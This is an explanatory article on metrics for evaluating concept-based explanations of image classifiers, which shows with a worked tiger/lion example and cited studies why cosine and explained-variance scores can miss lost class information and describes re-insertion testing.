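# Evaluation metrics for feature-level explanations of image classifiers

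## What is a feature-level explanation, and what should its score measure?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as tiger, lion and police van. Most classifiers today are neural networks. They learn a rule from examples and store it in millions of weights, but nobody can tell what the rule is by reading the weights. A feature-level explanation explains a network's decision using its internal features, which are the quantities the network computes from the pixels to produce the scores. It typically lists a few features with the importance of each, along with sample pictures from which a reader can guess what each feature stands for.

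Researchers have proposed many ways to produce feature-level explanations, and the results differ. Evaluation metrics are meant to identify which explanations are better. To compare the metrics, we first need to know what kind of object they score and what "better" means for it.

### Encoder, features and head

An image classifier can be split at some layer into two parts. The first part, the encoder g, turns an image x into a list of numbers h = g(x), called the feature vector. The second part, the head f, turns the feature vector into class scores, so the whole classifier computes f(g(x)). *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) uses this notation; other papers use f for the encoder and g for the head.

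In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, the features keep a spatial layout. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of the network VGG-16. At its fifth convolutional layer, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has become a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 numbers at each, and each position responds to a square of 164 by 164 pixels in the original. The 512 numbers belong to 512 channels, each of which is the output of one learned filter across the grid. Many later networks average every channel over the grid and finish with a single linear layer. If one cuts such a network just before that layer, the head is simply

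z_c = w_c · h + b_c

where w_c holds one weight per feature for class c, b_c is a constant (the bias), and z_c is the logit of the class, its raw score.

Classifiers convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Evaluators often prefer to work with the logits, because a change in any class's logit changes the probabilities of all the other classes. The difference between two logits, the margin, is easier to interpret because the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(z_a − z_b) regardless of the other logits. A margin of zero means the two classes are equally probable, and a margin of 3 means one is about twenty times as probable as the other.

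The classifier's weights stay frozen during an evaluation. If an evaluator retrained the head to suit the explanation, they would be scoring an explanation of a different classifier.

A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. Suppose an encoder produces three features, which stand for "texture common to all images", "stripes" and "mane", and for one picture they come out as h = (10, 2, 1). The tiger weights are (0.1, 2, −1), the lion weights are (0.1, −1, 2), and both biases are zero. Then

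tiger logit = 0.1 × 10 + 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 4

lion logit = 0.1 × 10 − 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 1

and the classifier chooses tiger with a margin of 3.

### What a pixel heatmap leaves out

The more familiar kind of explanation is the heatmap, which colours each pixel according to its influence on the score. A common slogan in this literature is that a heatmap gives the "where" and a feature-level explanation adds the "what". *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50, a widely used image network, classified as "shovel". The heatmap marks a region but does not show whether its colour, texture or shape raised the shovel score. The feature-level explanation of the same error identifies two features: dirt, which is common in training pictures of shovels, and something like the ski trousers that people wear to clear snow.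 These names are the researchers' interpretation of the sample pictures.

The CRAFT paper reports a test of whether explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions. Participants studied its decisions alongside explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images. The utility score divides their accuracy by that of people who had no explanations. On pictures of huskies and wolves, where the task was to spot a bias in the classifier, CRAFT scored 1.53 and the best heatmap 1.34. On fossil leaves, the scores were 1.15 and 1.13. On two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, worse than no explanation, and no heatmap beat that baseline either. Fel (2024) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, that heatmaps suffice for finding biases in simple settings but do little in complex ones. The fox result suggests that naming the features does not solve this problem by itself.

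### The kinds of feature, and how methods find them

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single channel, which is already part of the network and doesn't have to be discovered. But Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and that the response to a recognisable thing may be spread over many neurons.

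Most methods therefore look for combinations of channels. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) orders the options from least to most freedom, starting with single channels, then directions in feature space at right angles to one another, then directions at any angle, and finally subspaces, each spanned by several directions. A direction or subspace that a method presents as one meaningful unit is called a concept.

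A good deal of this variety reduces to one problem. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, stack the feature vectors of many images as the rows of a matrix A and look for a small dictionary of directions V, with coefficients U, such that A ≈ UVᵀ. The methods differ in what they demand of U and V:

- k-means clustering allows each row only one direction;
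- principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles;
- non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers, so that concepts can add up but never cancel;
- a sparse autoencoder lets a network compute U and limits how many coefficients may differ from zero.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduces ACE, which cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions, enlarges each segment to full input size and runs it through the encoder. ACE then clusters the resulting activations with k-means and removes the outliers. Each remaining cluster is a concept.

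*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, which applies NMF to the feature map itself instead of using segments, so every grid position contributes a vector. Multiplying the coefficients by the directions gives an approximate feature map, which the head can use to compute a prediction. ACE provides no way to compute a prediction from its explanation.

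CRAFT also uses NMF, but on averaged activations of image crops. It selects the images that the classifier assigned to the class, rightly or wrongly, because the aim is to explain the classifier rather than the labels. If a concept looks incoherent, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and applies NMF again to their activations at an earlier layer.

In ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues train the concept directions jointly with a small network that maps concept scores back into feature space, so that the original head can recover the right class from the concept scores alone. To make the concepts more readable, a further term in the objective pulls each direction towards its nearest image patches and pushes the directions apart.

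In MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues group feature vectors by sparse subspace clustering, which finds vectors that can be written as combinations of a few others in the same group. PCA within each group then gives a basis for a subspace. The part of feature space that the concepts don't cover becomes one leftover concept, so the decomposition loses nothing.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer. The version that Stevens and colleagues use takes features h, computes activations u = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and reconstructs the features as ĥ = W_dec u + b_dec. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the activity of u, so only a few units respond to any one input. Their SAEs have 24,576 hidden units and are trained without class labels.

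The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of method. Zhang and colleagues favour the last layer, where the head is linear and a concept has the same weight for every image. The CRAFT paper objects that late layers blend distinct concepts together in order to separate the classes cleanly, so it goes back to earlier layers. Both points seem right, so the layer that is easiest to score may not be the one with the most readable features.

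### How a feature gets its importance

ACE takes its importance score from an earlier method, TCAV. The TCAV score of a concept is the fraction of the class's images whose class score would rise if their features were moved slightly in the concept's direction. It ignores the size of the effect. It is also based only on small steps, and Yeh and colleagues observe that it can miss a concept whose effect on the output is not linear.

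CRAFT instead multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the features, and runs the head. It then estimates the share of the variation in the output that involves a given concept, alone or in combination with others, which statisticians call the total Sobol index. ConceptSHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much adding a concept to each possible set of the others improves the set's ability to recover the prediction. An SAE gives its units activations but no importance for a class, so Stevens and colleagues change the value of one unit and compare the classifier's output before and after.

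When the classifier's head is linear, each concept's contribution to a logit can be computed directly instead of estimated. MCD splits the feature vector into one part per concept, h = h¹ + h² + …, and computes each part's contribution as its dot product with the class weights, w_c · hˡ. These contributions plus the bias equal the logit exactly. ICE computes contributions in much the same way, but its factorisation leaves a remainder, so the sum is only approximate.

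Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a related result about three common rules for measuring a concept's contribution: removing the concept, inserting it alone, and multiplying its coefficient by the gradient. All three give the same contributions whenever the path from concept coefficients to logit is linear up to a constant. The rules can therefore differ only at earlier layers, where the rest of the network makes the path nonlinear.

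### Faithfulness and interpretability

An explanation is interpretable if people can tell what its features stand for. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier computes.

Plausibility and faithfulness need different evidence. Ghorbani and colleagues asked about thirty people to pick the odd one out among six image segments. They succeeded 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with concepts that humans had labelled by hand. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but no evidence that the classifier uses them, since a coherent cluster could have no effect on any logit. Conversely, a reader who went by plausibility would mark ACE down for ranking players' jerseys above the ball as the most important concept for "basketball". But Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, so a network could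 easily have learned to rely on jerseys, and a faithful explanation would then have to include them.

Making an explanation more faithful to the classifier may make it harder to interpret, and vice versa. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PCA reproduced the classifier's predictions best, with NMF close behind, but people found the NMF concepts easier to interpret. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that methods that favour readable concepts during their search may make the classifier look more interpretable than it is.

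Even "faithful" has more than one definition. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to reflect the model's behaviour accurately, while Kumar and Ahuja require it to reflect the internal computation. An explanation can meet the first definition but not the second, because two different computations may produce the same outputs on every image tested.

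### Why there is no answer key

Evaluators score a classifier by comparing its answers with labels, but nobody has labels for explanations of a trained network. An evaluator with the weights can recompute every number in a frozen classifier, but those numbers do not determine how to group several hundred channels into a handful of units, or how to divide the credit for a decision among those units.

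The list of features depends on the extraction method, and with PCA it also depends a good deal on which images are used. The 2023 framework paper by Fel and colleagues extracted concepts repeatedly from different subsets of the data, each with a thousand images, and measured how much the concepts changed. For ResNet50, the instability was 0.38 with PCA, 0.14 with NMF and 0.08 with k-means. Stability doesn't show that the features are correct, since a method can return the same misleading clusters every time.

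Two rules for assigning credit to features can disagree without either being wrong about the classifier. Yeh and colleagues describe a classifier whose output is the exclusive-or of m independent binary features, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows all but one of the features can predict the output no better than by tossing a coin. A rule that removes one feature at a time therefore gives every feature all the credit, while Shapley values give each feature 1/m of it.

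In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each is correct relative to its own assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey does not cover concept methods, but this difficulty also applies to them, since assigning importance to concepts is the same problem in another space.

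Researchers can build a dataset in which known concepts determine the label, as Yeh and colleagues did. This helps, but it provides ground truth only about the data, so they must still assume that the network learned to use those concepts.

### The questions a score may answer

There is nothing to compare an explanation against, so a score has to test one of several things that should be true if the explanation is good. Kumar and Ahuja observe that each new concept-discovery method came with its own measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement* traces such differences to three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. For feature-level explanations, there are about five such claims.

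A similarity-based score measures how closely the retained or rebuilt feature vector matches the full one, for instance by the angle between them or the squared error of the reconstruction. It does not use the head, so in the tiger example it would compare some reduced version of (10, 2, 1) with the original vector and ignore the weights.

A score can measure whether the features that an explanation marks as important are sufficient for the classifier's decision. To test this, we keep the set S of important features and replace every other feature with a baseline value, such as zero or its average, to get h_S. The explanation is sufficient for class c to the extent that z_c(h_S) stays close to z_c(h). We can also compare the margin, or just the winning class. Kůr and colleagues define a stricter and a looser measure of sufficiency. The stricter one, fidelity error, compares the original output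 with the frozen head's output on the rebuilt features. The looser one, model completeness error, measures how well the best possible head could recover the original output from the concepts. An explanation can pass the looser test but fail the stricter one if the concepts preserve the information in a form that the actual head cannot use.

Comprehensiveness measures whether the features in S are needed for the output. It is the fall in the output when those features are removed and the rest are kept, z_c(h) − z_c(h_rest). This property is separate from sufficiency. Suppose a classifier labels an image "tiger" if it detects either stripes or orange fur. In a picture with both, stripes are sufficient for the label, but removing them doesn't change it. If the classifier instead requires both features, removing the stripes changes the label, but stripes alone are not enough to produce it.

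Ghorbani and colleagues applied both ideas to concepts, looking for the smallest sufficient set and the smallest destroying set. They tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, adding or removing concepts in the images themselves. Adding the five most important concepts restored accuracy to about 80 per cent of its original level, and removing them made more than 80 per cent of the previously correct predictions wrong.

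A score should measure whether an explanation ranks features correctly. An explanation might select the right ten features but put them in a useless order, which matters to a reader who looks only at the top three. Testing the order requires adding or removing features step by step and tracking the classifier's output at each step. Ghorbani and colleagues also ran their test in random and reverse order for comparison.

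A score can measure whether the explanation as displayed accounts for the classifier's output. A reader of an ICE or CRAFT explanation sees sample pictures and a few numbers, but not the rebuilt feature vector that the head receives in a sufficiency test. Kůr and colleagues measure one form of the mismatch between display and output with their attribution error, the difference between the classifier's output and the sum of the displayed contributions plus a baseline. Kumar and Ahuja instead use a surrogate, a function that predicts the output from the explanation. They want the surrogate to be as simple as possible because it stands in for the arithmetic that a person would have to do in their head. A surrogate that needs its own neural network may predict the logits very well even if a reader can't infer "tiger" from the pictures and numbers.

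## Why can a high similarity score hide the loss of class information?

Similarity scores usually weight every direction in feature space equally, but the classifier's head does not. A small change in one direction can switch the predicted class, while a large change in another can leave it the same. A reduced feature vector can therefore be very close to the original and still lead the head to predict a different class.

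### What each score compares

Let h be the original feature vector and ĥ the version that the explanation keeps or rebuilds. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between them:

cos(h, ĥ) = (h · ĥ) / (‖h‖ ‖ĥ‖)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Doubling ĥ doesn't change the cosine, but it doubles every feature's contribution to the logits.

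If the features form a grid, each position has its own cosine, and the evaluator has to combine them. Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026), in *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, trained models to predict how an edit to a picture, such as painting a car blue, changes its feature map. They scored each prediction by the median cosine over the grid. One of their networks, ConvNeXt, ends with a 9 by 9 grid, so 40 of the 81 vectors could be badly wrong while the median stayed high. For edits to a small part of the picture, they took the median over the affected positions only.

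Squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², takes length into account but depends on the scale of the features, so an error of 4 may be large in one network and negligible in another. Explained variance removes this dependence by dividing the error by the spread of the features over a set of images:

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is the average over the images and h̄ is the mean feature vector. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than giving every image the mean. The ratio on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so the two scores always add up to 1.

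Explained variance measures how much of the variance in the original activations a reconstruction preserves, but researchers often read it as a measure of information. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a value of 0.9978 on test images and concludes that the SAE preserves most of the information in the original activations. The score doesn't show whether the missing 0.22 per cent of the variance includes what separates one aircraft from another.

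Other scores compare pictures. They require a second network, a decoder, that turns features back into an image. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, froze an image encoder and trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs to reproduce each one from its features. There are several ways to compare the result with the original photograph. The structural similarity index (SSIM) uses the brightness and contrast of the two images x and y:

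SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

where μ is an image's average brightness, σ² is the variance of its pixels, σ_xy is the covariance of the two images, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that prevent division by zero. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both pictures through a standard network, AlexNet in the study by Krey and colleagues, and adds up the weighted squared distances between their features at several layers. Lower values of LPIPS mean closer pictures. Allakhverdov and colleagues instead take the cosine between embeddings, which are summary vectors that another network computes for each picture. Evaluators can use the same kind of cosine to compare a picture with a sentence.

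Another problem with image scores is that they measure the decoder as well as the features. A decoder may leave out something that the features contain, or add something that they don't, because it has learned what pictures usually look like. Krey and colleagues reconstruct images with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures, and say it remains unclear how much this model and their predicted features each contribute.

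Cosine is also used in scores that compare images with one another, rather than features before and after. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines an SAE unit's monosemanticity score as the average cosine between the embeddings of pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. In a study, 71 participants chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and their choices agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Like the odd-one-out test of ACE's concepts, this agreement is evidence of coherence only.

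### Which part of the error matters

Suppose that the head is linear, so z_c = w_c · h + b_c, and let e = h − ĥ be the error. The margin of class a over class b on the original features is

m = (w_a − w_b) · h + (b_a − b_b)

Substituting ĥ = h − e gives the margin on the rebuilt features:

m̂ = m − (w_a − w_b) · e

The biases cancel in the change in margin, which depends on the error only through its dot product with w_a − w_b. Any part of the error perpendicular to that direction has no effect on the margin, however large it is, but squared error includes that part in full.

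In a real network, much of feature space has no effect on any margin. ResNet50 has 2,048 features before its last layer and 1,000 ImageNet classes. The differences between the 1,000 weight vectors span at most 999 dimensions, so errors in at least 1,049 dimensions leave every margin unchanged. With the same features and only two classes, that number would rise to 2,047, because the margin would depend on a single direction.

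The same equation gives a guarantee in the other direction. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the error can reduce the margin by at most ‖w_a − w_b‖ ‖e‖. If a is ahead of b to begin with, their order can't flip as long as

‖e‖ < m / ‖w_a − w_b‖

The right-hand side is the distance from h to the boundary where the two classes tie, which we call the safe radius. We take the smallest safe radius across all rival classes, so any change to h smaller than this leaves the decision the same.

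The head is not linear at earlier layers, so the guarantee needs an upper limit L on how fast the margin can change as the features move. The safe radius is then m / L. A reasonably tight limit is hard to find for a deep network, so the guarantee is most useful at the last layer.

Even there, it describes the worst case, in which the error points straight at the boundary. An error in a random direction would do much less damage, because in 2,048 dimensions its component along any one direction is typically about 1/45 of its length.

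However, explanation methods make systematic errors. PCA and SAEs minimise squared error with a limited number of components, so they tend to reproduce the directions in which features vary most and neglect the others. Whether that harms the classification depends on where the class differences are. A good reconstruction will preserve differences in high-variance directions, but the method will tend to lose those in low-variance directions first, with almost no reduction in its score.

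### The tiger example

In the example from the previous section, the features are texture, stripes and mane, and h = (10, 2, 1). Texture adds the same amount to both logits. The table gives the scores for two explanations, each of which sets the features it leaves out to zero. The last row is for a picture of a lion with the same texture as the tiger.

| Feature vector | Cosine with h | Squared error | Tiger logit | Lion logit | Prediction |
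|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (10, 2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | tiger |
| Texture and mane (10, 0, 1) | 0.981 | 4 | 0 | 3 | lion |
| Stripes alone (0, 2, 0) | 0.195 | 101 | 4 | −2 | tiger |
| Picture of a lion (10, 1, 2) | 0.990 | 2 | 1 | 4 | lion |

Both similarity scores are higher for the explanation that changes the prediction. When an explanation replaces features with zero, the cosine is the length of what remains divided by the original length. The squared length of h is 100 + 4 + 1 = 105. Keeping texture and mane retains 101, so the cosine is √(101/105) = 0.981. Keeping only stripes retains 4, so the cosine is √(4/105) = 0.195. The cosine therefore mostly measures whether the explanation kept texture, a feature that can't affect the choice between tiger and lion.

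A cosine of 0.981 means little here, because the lion picture's features are closer to the tiger's than the retained features are, even though the classifier correctly classifies the lion as a different animal. An evaluator who reports a cosine should also report the cosine between pictures of different classes, to show whether unrelated pictures score as high.

The margin equation explains the predictions. The difference between the tiger and lion weights is (0, 3, −3), which has length 4.24, so the safe radius is 3 / 4.24 = 0.71. Dropping stripes causes an error of (0, 2, 0), which has length 2 and is outside the safe radius. It lowers the margin by 3 × 2 = 6, from 3 to −3. Keeping only stripes causes a much longer error, (10, 0, 1), but the margin rises from 3 to 6 because the texture part has no effect and the mane part removes evidence for lion. An error outside the safe radius therefore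 may or may not change the prediction.

An even smaller error can make the two classes' logits equal. The vector (10, 1.5, 1.5) is 0.71 away from h, in the direction that closes the gap between the logits fastest, and it gives both classes a logit of 2.5. Its cosine similarity with h is still 0.998.

Explained variance avoids one of these problems because it subtracts the mean. If texture were 10 in every picture, it would have no variance, and an explanation would get no credit for keeping it. But suppose texture varies across pictures with a standard deviation of 5, while stripes and mane each have a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 25 + 1 + 1 = 27. An explanation that replaces stripes with their average in every picture loses 1 of the 27, so its explained variance is still 0.963, even though it has discarded one of the two features that separate tigers from lions.

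### Do class differences lie in low-variance directions?

The example was built to make similarity fail, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The evidence from real networks is suggestive, but most of it doesn't come from measuring a classifier's output.

The clearest case comes from pixel data. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) divides images into the directions that explain the most pixel variance and those that explain the least, then compares how well each part supports classification. Keeping the low-variance part gave higher test accuracy than keeping the high-variance part, whatever share of the directions was removed. The paper also argues that two models can reach the same reconstruction loss and differ drastically in how useful they are for recognition. The pixel result shows only that reconstruction and classification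 can depend on different parts of the data. The problem is probably milder in the last layers of a classifier, because training favors features with large class differences.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar imbalance inside a vision network. Some networks produce a few extremely large activations, and these can cause most of the variance to lie along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside this direction "content". If the first component holds a share w₁ of the variance, the total error is a weighted average:

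FVU_total = w₁ FVU_first + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

If an SAE reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, its total FVU is about (1 − w₁) FVU_content. When w₁ is close to 1, the total can be tiny even if the SAE reconstructs the content badly.

Their vision experiment used DINOv2-base, a network that learns from images without labels. They trained SAEs with 6,144 units on activations from the middle of the network, using 512 training images, 128 test images and three random seeds. The first component held 96.2 per cent of the variance. The total FVU was 0.013, which would normally count as excellent. The content FVU, which excludes that component, was 0.343, meaning that the SAEs failed to reconstruct about a third of the remaining variation. The total FVU understated this error by a factor of 26.

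A second version of the network has registers, which are extra positions where it can store intermediate results instead of using background patches of the image. In this version, the first component held only 4 per cent of the variance, and the SAEs had a total FVU of 0.428 and a content FVU of 0.441. The two networks' SAEs were fairly close on content FVU, but comparing only total FVU would make the first network's SAEs seem over thirty times better.

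This experiment shows that explained variance can hide a large error, but it doesn't show that the error contains class information, because Delisle and Tan did not attach a classification head to DINOv2 or measure any output in the vision experiment. The direction that dominates the variance may itself be relevant, since language models use such a direction to control attention.

The rest of the study concerns language models, where Delisle and Tan did measure the output. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but left 33 per cent of the content unexplained. They then trained SAEs on activations without the first component and added it back afterwards. In the models with a dominant component, this reduced the content error and lessened the damage to the language model's predictions by up to 44 per cent. Another treatment, which rescales the directions to make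 their variances more equal, lowered the content error for Qwen by 39 per cent but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value. Ranking the Qwen SAEs with and without rescaling by total FVU would therefore favour the one with the higher content error.

### A good reconstruction from the wrong features

An explanation also has to identify the right features, and a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each data point a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of total and active units, and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE unit had a cosine similarity above 0.8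 with it.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it fixes the number of active units for every data point, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

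The experiment's explained variance of 0.7 is modest compared with the 0.99 that some vision studies report, and its synthetic data have no classes, so it doesn't measure how much class information an SAE loses. But it does show that a network can rebuild a vector from directions unrelated to the ones that produced it, since almost none of the SAE's units matched the true features.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs trained on language models with baselines in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values. The baselines reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for the fully trained SAEs, and came similarly close on three other common tests. This suggests that a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features. However, one of the baselines is less random than it sounds, because each direction can turn up to 37 degrees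 from its starting direction (a cosine of at least 0.8).

On other data, explained variance does distinguish learned features from random ones. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to embeddings of Earth-observation data. With 16 active features per pixel, the learned directions left 2.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, while fixed random directions left 22 per cent. A random baseline is worth reporting next to the score because it shows how much of the score comes from learning.

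### Similarity and class in the same feature space

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether similar features imply the same class. They studied explanations that justify a prediction by showing the most similar training example. Their identical class test checks whether that example belongs to the class the model predicted. They ran it on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, sampling 500 test cases for each model and repeating this ten times.

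The nearest example had the right class 67 per cent of the time with cosine similarity on the raw inputs, and 89 per cent of the time with cosine similarity on the last hidden layer. So even with the features the classification head uses, the nearest example belonged to a different class in about one case out of nine. The dot product on the same layer did much worse, at 58 per cent. Hanawa and colleagues traced failures of this kind to a few training examples with very long feature vectors, which were rated "most similar" to test cases of many different classes.

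The best measure was the cosine between gradients, which passed 99.6 per cent of the time. An example's gradient is the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to fit that example better. For a linear classifier, this measure equals the cosine between the inputs multiplied by the cosine between the two prediction errors. The second factor can be negative only if the examples belong to different classes. Gradient cosine does well partly because its definition includes class information, so the result supports using the model's output in the comparison more than it supports using gradients in particular.

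The test is limited as evidence about feature-level explanations because it compares different examples rather than an original with its reconstruction, and because the figures above are averages that include text and tabular data. A reconstruction can also be much closer to its original than any training example is, which makes a change of class less likely.

The study by Krey and colleagues addresses the question more directly because it reports both cosine similarity and a classifier's predictions. They froze two image networks, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, and trained a new linear head for each to recognise 196 classes of car. They then compared the head's predictions on the features the networks computed from edited pictures with its predictions on the features their own models predicted for the same edits. Classification was not significantly worse on the predicted features. This result supports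 similarity as a metric, since training had rewarded the models mainly for a high cosine and the predicted features still kept the class information.

However, the study did not check whether the pictures with a lower cosine were the ones whose class changed, so it neither finds a divergence nor rules one out. It is also an easy case because the models start from all of the original features and don't have to discard any, while an explanation that keeps ten concepts has to discard a great deal.

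Other results from the same study show why a cosine between whole feature vectors may overstate the match. Krey and colleagues also subtracted the original features from both the edited and the predicted features, then compared the two changes. For rotations and conversion to grey, the average cosine between the changes was about 0.82 to 0.87. For horizontal mirroring, the changes were nearly at right angles, even though the ordinary scores for geometric edits were generally high. Features that an edit leaves unchanged contribute to the ordinary cosine, much as texture does in the tiger example.

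They also asked a vision-language model whether each edit was visible in the reconstructed image. Successful edits tended to have higher cosines, but the cosines of successful and failed edits overlapped heavily. For bedroom images, a successful edit had a higher cosine than a failed one roughly 61 per cent of the time in a typical setting, where chance would give 50. For LPIPS, the figure was about 54 per cent. The model sometimes makes mistakes, which may explain some of the overlap.

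### What similarity scores are good for

Similarity is still useful because a cosine or an FVU doesn't require a choice of class, while the margin depends on which two classes we compare. An explanation may preserve the margin between tiger and lion but destroy the one between tiger and leopard. A network such as DINOv2 has no classes until someone adds a classification head, so a similarity score may be the only one available. Allakhverdov and colleagues use reconstructions this way to compare two related image encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Their decoder recovered pictures more accurately from SigLIP2, whose training includes tasks such as captioning and filling in hidden parts of images. This result concerns how much the features retain for any purpose, which no single classifier could have shown.

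Similarity can also reveal losses that a classifier's output doesn't show. Stripes alone are enough for the classifier to choose tiger, but the cosine of 0.195 shows that the texture, which another task might need, is missing. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes an extreme case in networks trained on ImageNet, where researchers completely changed an image's content while keeping all 1,000 logits the same. A score based only on the logits couldn't distinguish the two images.

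Finally, an evaluator who knows the safe radius can be sure the prediction hasn't changed if the error is shorter than that radius. In the tiger example, where the biases are zero, a cosine above about 0.9976 gives the same assurance. With unequal biases, a cosine alone can't, because shrinking a vector may change the prediction even though the vector's direction stays the same.

The required similarity varies from picture to picture. If the tiger's margin were 0.3 instead of 3, with the same weights, the safe radius would fall from 0.71 to 0.07. So no fixed threshold, such as a cosine of 0.95, can guarantee that an explanation has kept the class information. The evaluator needs the class weights to work out the right threshold for each picture, and with those weights can run the head on ĥ in just one more multiplication and see which class scores highest.

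## How does re-insertion test what the retained features carry?

Re-insertion tests whether an explanation has kept the class information by feeding the retained features back into the classifier. The evaluator replaces the activation at one layer with a version rebuilt from the explanation, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with the original output. The image and the weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output must come from what the explanation left out or distorted.

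Papers use different names for the test. In their comparison of faithfulness measures, Kumar and Ahuja call it "Reconstruct → Original Model" and apply this label to CRAFT, ICE and, with an extra trained network, ConceptSHAP. The ConceptSHAP paper calls its score completeness. Activation substitution is a broader term for any experiment that swaps one internal activation for another.

### The procedure

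1. Choose a layer and split the classifier there into an encoder g and a head f.
2. Run the image through the encoder to get h = g(x), and record the original output f(h).
3. Express h in the explanation's units. Channels need no conversion, while concepts need a coefficient for each direction and an SAE needs the activation of each unit.
4. Keep the values of a chosen set S, such as the five most important concepts.
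5. Replace every other value with a baseline value.
6. Turn the result back into a feature vector, h_S.
7. Run the frozen head on h_S and record f(h_S).
8. Compare f(h_S) with f(h), and average the comparison over many images.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 with random sets of the same size as S.

If the head is linear and the units are single features, the margin equation from the previous section gives the result without running anything. With v_j as the baseline value of feature j, it becomes

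m_S = m − Σ_{j not in S} (w_{a,j} − w_{b,j})(h_j − v_j)

A removed feature has no effect on the margin if its value equals the baseline. At earlier layers there is no such formula for the effect of removing a feature, so the evaluator has to run the rest of the network.

The choice of baseline can change whether an explanation seems to strengthen or weaken the decision, so a score means little unless the baseline is known. Suppose we keep only stripes in the tiger example. With a baseline of zero, the margin rises from 3 to 6. If we instead use each feature's average over all pictures, and the average for mane is 1.5, the margin falls from 3 to 1.5.

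Step 6 can introduce a baseline that the evaluator didn't choose. An SAE adds a fixed vector, b_dec, to every reconstruction, so switching off all its units gives b_dec rather than zero. Running the head once with S empty is therefore a useful check. If the head still predicts the class, that prediction can't be attributed to the retained features.

The effect of removing a feature depends on the layer. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares how a classifier processes an image with how it processes a matched copy that lacks one visual cue. As the image passes through the network, the cue's influence becomes less local and eventually hard to remove. At a late layer, removing a concept only at the grid positions where the cue appeared may therefore leave much of the cue's influence in place.

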